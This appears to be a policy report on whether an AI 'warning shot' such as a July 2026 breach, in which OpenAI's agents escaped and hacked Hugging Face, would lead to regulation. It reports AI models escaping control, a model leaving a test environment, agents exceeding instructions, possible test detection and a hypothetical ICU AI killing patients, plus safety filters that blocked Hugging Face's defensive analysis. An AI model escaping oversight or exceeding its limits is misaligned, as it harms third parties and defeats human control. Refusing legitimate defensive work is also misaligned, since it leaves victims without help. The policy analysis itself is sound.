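The ozone treaty is a good precedent. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. The UN's environment agency had already set up a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed on two treaties about nuclear accidents within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which already employed nuclear experts and treaty drafters, helped them.

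But the most readily available idea may be the wrong one. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Klonick (2026) argues that a kill switch is for a machine too powerful to control, whereas the breach happened because a company had turned off its own safeguards. Klonick adds that bad rules are hard to remove once people have built their systems around them, as with cookie notices on websites. Klonick would prefer incident reporting, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act already included the first two, so having a better plan ready was not enough to get it passed.

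### Teach people to recognise the danger

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is callous to hope for a disaster when the purpose of safety work is to prevent one. She also thinks a disaster would persuade few people who had not already learned what it would mean.

In one of her examples, an AI that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following are arguing about end-of-life care.

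Elmore says a warning shot works when people already know what evidence would convince them, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was one for her. She knew enough about linguistics to have firm views on how hard it would be for a machine to hold a conversation, and within months of seeing one do it, she had left her job and founded PauseAI US. The research on gun laws fits her view. Republican legislatures loosened restrictions after mass shootings, so legislators' existing beliefs seem to have shaped their response.

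But public education may matter less than who announces the event. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists earlier incidents that drew little response. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the account was deep inside a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the July breach got more attention partly because OpenAI itself stressed its seriousness. If so, a credible messenger can quickly achieve some of what Elmore expects from years of campaigning. The cases differ in other ways, though, and the alarm over Mythos had already prepared some officials to take the breach seriously.

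By autumn most Americans shared much of Elmore's concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held this view and that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

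One-off polls can't show how much the breach changed people's minds. Public concern alone isn't enough to produce a law, since Congress had still passed none by December. Elmore answers that many people agree with her but care more about other issues, so campaigners still have to turn agreement into pressure.

### Expect a weak or harmful response

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, expect much less from a crisis. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. The warning signs may also be too gradual to alarm anyone. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect people to be used to failed escape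 attempts by the time an AI escapes for good.

They also doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents as other engineers do. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed its three astronauts. NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven missions it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers can't examine a failure in that much detail, because they don't understand what goes on inside the models they train. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

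Governments may also use a shock to do something unrelated or dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government found an excuse to do it. A shock can speed up a race, too. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by spending far more on science and space. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage.

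OpenAI's response to the breach was more thorough than Yudkowsky and Soares might have expected. The company traced part of the agents' behaviour to rewards from training and began rewarding models for stopping when a task was impossible. But GPT-6.1 Astra later went beyond its instructions in tests, so OpenAI had not reliably removed the cause it found.

A lesson from a weak model can still help with a stronger one. If a breach leads a government to put evaluators inside AI companies, those evaluators will already be there when a more dangerous model arrives. This assumes they can recognise the danger, which is harder if models can detect that they are being tested.

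### Could leaders act without a disaster?

Some campaigners think oil spills and reactor accidents are the wrong comparison for AI. They argue that politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives were not at risk. A single AI incident could kill everyone, so leaders who understood this would treat the risk like a possible war. Governments realised how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

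That example also counts against the argument. Governments understood the danger and built the bomb anyway, and the two rivals never agreed on how to disarm. Leaders who fear for their own lives have a reason to stop only if they think stopping will make them safer. If they expect a rival to carry on regardless, they may prefer to stay ahead, as developers do in Tan's model.

Still, the US government did act in 2026 before any AI disaster. Kahn and Forlini report that the director of the CIA and the head of the National Security Agency had voiced grave concerns about how well the newest models could hack. In June the government imposed its export controls on Mythos and Fable. Around the same time, it asked OpenAI to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The government was responding mainly to what the models could do, before the public knew of any great harm. But the officials were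 worried about cyberattacks on banks and government networks, which are a familiar danger. They might not respond the same way to a warning about human extinction.

### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In 2026, researchers who favour halting frontier AI development published eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. They applied the criteria to events such as an AI-assisted pandemic, grading each event pass, uncertain or fail on most of them. The table below applies all eight to the Hugging Face breach, with grades assigned by this report's author.

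| Criterion | What it requires | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse | Uncertain | New laws could take years to apply |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Uncertain | The story was vivid, but nobody was hurt |
| Sudden | Its effects come in a short time, before people can get used to them | Pass | The attack and both companies' disclosures came within two weeks |
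| Unexpected | It goes beyond what the audience thought plausible | Pass | It surprised many officials |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Pass | OpenAI said its own models did it |
| Backlash | It makes people hostile to further AI development | Uncertain | Some people wanted limits and others wanted more AI |
| Response available | A good policy is ready and has influential supporters | Uncertain | Several bills were ready, but they had gaps |

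The **timely** criterion is hard to grade because nobody knows how much time is left to act. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* notes that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. Yet most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until mid-2028 at the earliest.

The Hugging Face breach was less visceral than the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline because it didn't interrupt anyone's daily life. Colonial supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. After criminals locked its billing systems, the company shut the pipeline and drivers queued for petrol. In a more sophisticated attack in 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but this made little lasting impression outside the security community.

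Whether the breach was unexpected depends on the audience. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret that AI developers had long expected something like it. But a strategy that counts on a crisis needs the event to surprise the people whose minds have to change, and on 3 August fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the breach "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

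The breach was unusually easy to attribute to AI because OpenAI named its own models. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the story the next day. People could accept that AI had carried out the breach and still disagree about the lesson. Klonick thinks the models escaped "because someone left the door open", which makes the breach a failure of management. Gwern's point that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event therefore applies even when everyone agrees on the facts.

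Adding up the grades would be misleading, because failing a single criterion could prevent reform. The breach did well on most of the criteria for getting noticed. Its uncertain grades are mainly on the criteria that help turn attention into restraint, and Congress noticed the breach but didn't pass a law. These grades were given in hindsight, though, and someone grading the breach in late July might have been more hopeful about the backlash.

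### When alarm leads to more AI

The same researchers warn that alarm over AI-assisted cyberattacks will most likely lead people to use more AI for defence. Anthropic argued for doing so when hackers misused Claude in 2025, saying that the abilities that help attackers are also crucial to defenders.

Similarly, after the July breach, Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, The Record reported. It turned instead to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Cyber Daily that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions, and Klonick complains that this turned the victim into a customer.

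Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open AI tools for security. Platformer saw it mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open models, which anyone can download.

Hugging Face's complaint was reasonable, since its own tools refused to help while it was under attack. Still, better defence is not a substitute for controlling the models that attack. Good defensive AI makes a company safer, but OpenAI's agents could have attacked another target. Defence is a workaround here, and companies that can't afford it remain exposed.

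Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expects governments to restrict open models with advanced hacking abilities. He told Kahn and Forlini that governments would then owe the public protection, because "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them".

### Commitments triggered by capabilities

Several tools could make reform depend less on how alarmed people feel. One is an if-then commitment, a developer's promise to take particular precautions if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, argued that people could agree on such promises without agreeing on whether the danger was close.

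The SHA-1 ban provides some historical support, since new research on the cost of an attack helped keep the ban on schedule. But that research was public, and outsiders usually can't test a developer's unreleased models. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

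The leading developers had such commitments in 2026, and OpenAI's contributed to its August pause. The breach also exposed the limits of these commitments. OpenAI's policy calls a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Platformer thought the models behind the breach seemed to meet that definition and asked OpenAI about it in July, but the company did not respond. OpenAI could have argued that one such flaw is not "many", and its own interpretation would have decided the matter because no outside body had the authority to rule on it.

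Toner suggests testing the best models inside each company regularly, perhaps every three months, instead of only before a release. Such tests could have covered the unreleased model behind the July breach.

### Reports of near misses

Davis-Besse is the clearest argument for reporting near misses, because a warning from there might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

AI near misses are harder to report usefully than nuclear ones. American reactors were similar enough that a lesson from one plant applied directly at another, while AI models change every few months. Agents also misbehave so often that minor reports could overwhelm a regulator. Developers may want to keep details from competitors, although INPO dealt with a related problem by keeping its findings confidential.

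The events of July and August suggest that many incidents go unreported. Anthropic found three similar cases only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether OpenAI came forward because the police were already investigating, and if so, how many other incidents nobody has heard about. Toner argues that no existing policy would have required OpenAI to tell even the government. California's law already required some incident reports, but its rule on loss of control excludes near misses.

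### Emergency plans

After Three Mile Island, the NRC refused to license new plants to operate without a satisfactory emergency plan. Planning for a reactor accident is relatively easy because the reactor's location is known. An AI model that copied itself to rented computers could be in several countries at once.

Mengesha and colleagues use almost the same example, arguing that a government should already know who would detect the escaped model, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would have to make a computing provider shut the model down. They argue that governments can answer these questions without predicting which crisis will come first. Britain's official list of risks ranked a flu pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, but the planning did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

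Their method has three steps:

1. Write scenarios that differ as much as possible. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, give eight combinations for each type of threat.
2. List what a government might need to do, and rate how useful and how feasible each action would be in each scenario.
3. Choose a strategy, such as favouring actions that help in many scenarios or preparing for the very worst, and see which actions come out on top.

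In a small trial, mobilizing government institutions and working with other countries ranked near the top under most strategies. If that result holds, governments could start preparing before they agree on how likely a disaster is. But the trial covered only 13 of 65 possible actions, no more than two people rated each one, and the team puts little weight on the rankings.

Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development worldwide. They want governments to build it before deciding whether to use it. No such system existed in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues found that Britain's risk register still treated AI as gradually worsening other dangers, not as a possible emergency in its own right.

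### Deadlines in law

Y2K and the browser makers' ban on SHA-1 certificates show that a firm deadline can get people to act when they would otherwise wait. But legislators can postpone a deadline set by statute, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI.

Legal deadlines were in use in 2026, and one worked well. The European Commission's new powers over general-purpose AI took effect on schedule in August, without legislators needing an incident to persuade them again. But setting a rule in advance also locks in its mistakes, and the AI Act's exemption for research and testing may be one of them. A legal duty for AI therefore needs both a start date and a date on which legislators must review it.

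### Liability and insurance

The best evidence for liability and insurance comes from the nuclear industry, where reactor owners shared the cost of a very large accident. The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide show that liability can also push AI companies to make changes.

Insurers would have trouble copying the nuclear arrangement for AI. They usually set prices from records of past losses, and there have been few large AI accidents. The worst disasters could also cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Families and states were already suing AI companies in 2026, but no law made developers share the cost of one another's accidents.

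### Gatekeepers for AI

Browser makers got websites to abandon SHA-1 because the sites depended on browsers. Cloud providers have some of the same power over AI developers, who need enormous amounts of computing. A provider could refuse to train a model for any company that had not passed an independent safety audit.

A browser maker lost little when a website had to replace its certificate, but a cloud provider that turned away a frontier developer would lose one of its largest customers. Some providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI themselves, so they could use safety rules against competitors or be lenient with their own models.

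In 2026 the US government was the clearest gatekeeper because of its export controls. Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that these controls already work as a kill switch and raise serious due process problems, since a company may have little chance to contest the decision.

An industry body with published rules might be fairer. Kahn and Forlini report that in July the White House was considering one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate one another. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a similar body, whose membership would be voluntary until its safety tests proved reliable. INPO also began without a legal requirement to join, but its members already needed a licence from the NRC, while AI developers do not yet need a licence.
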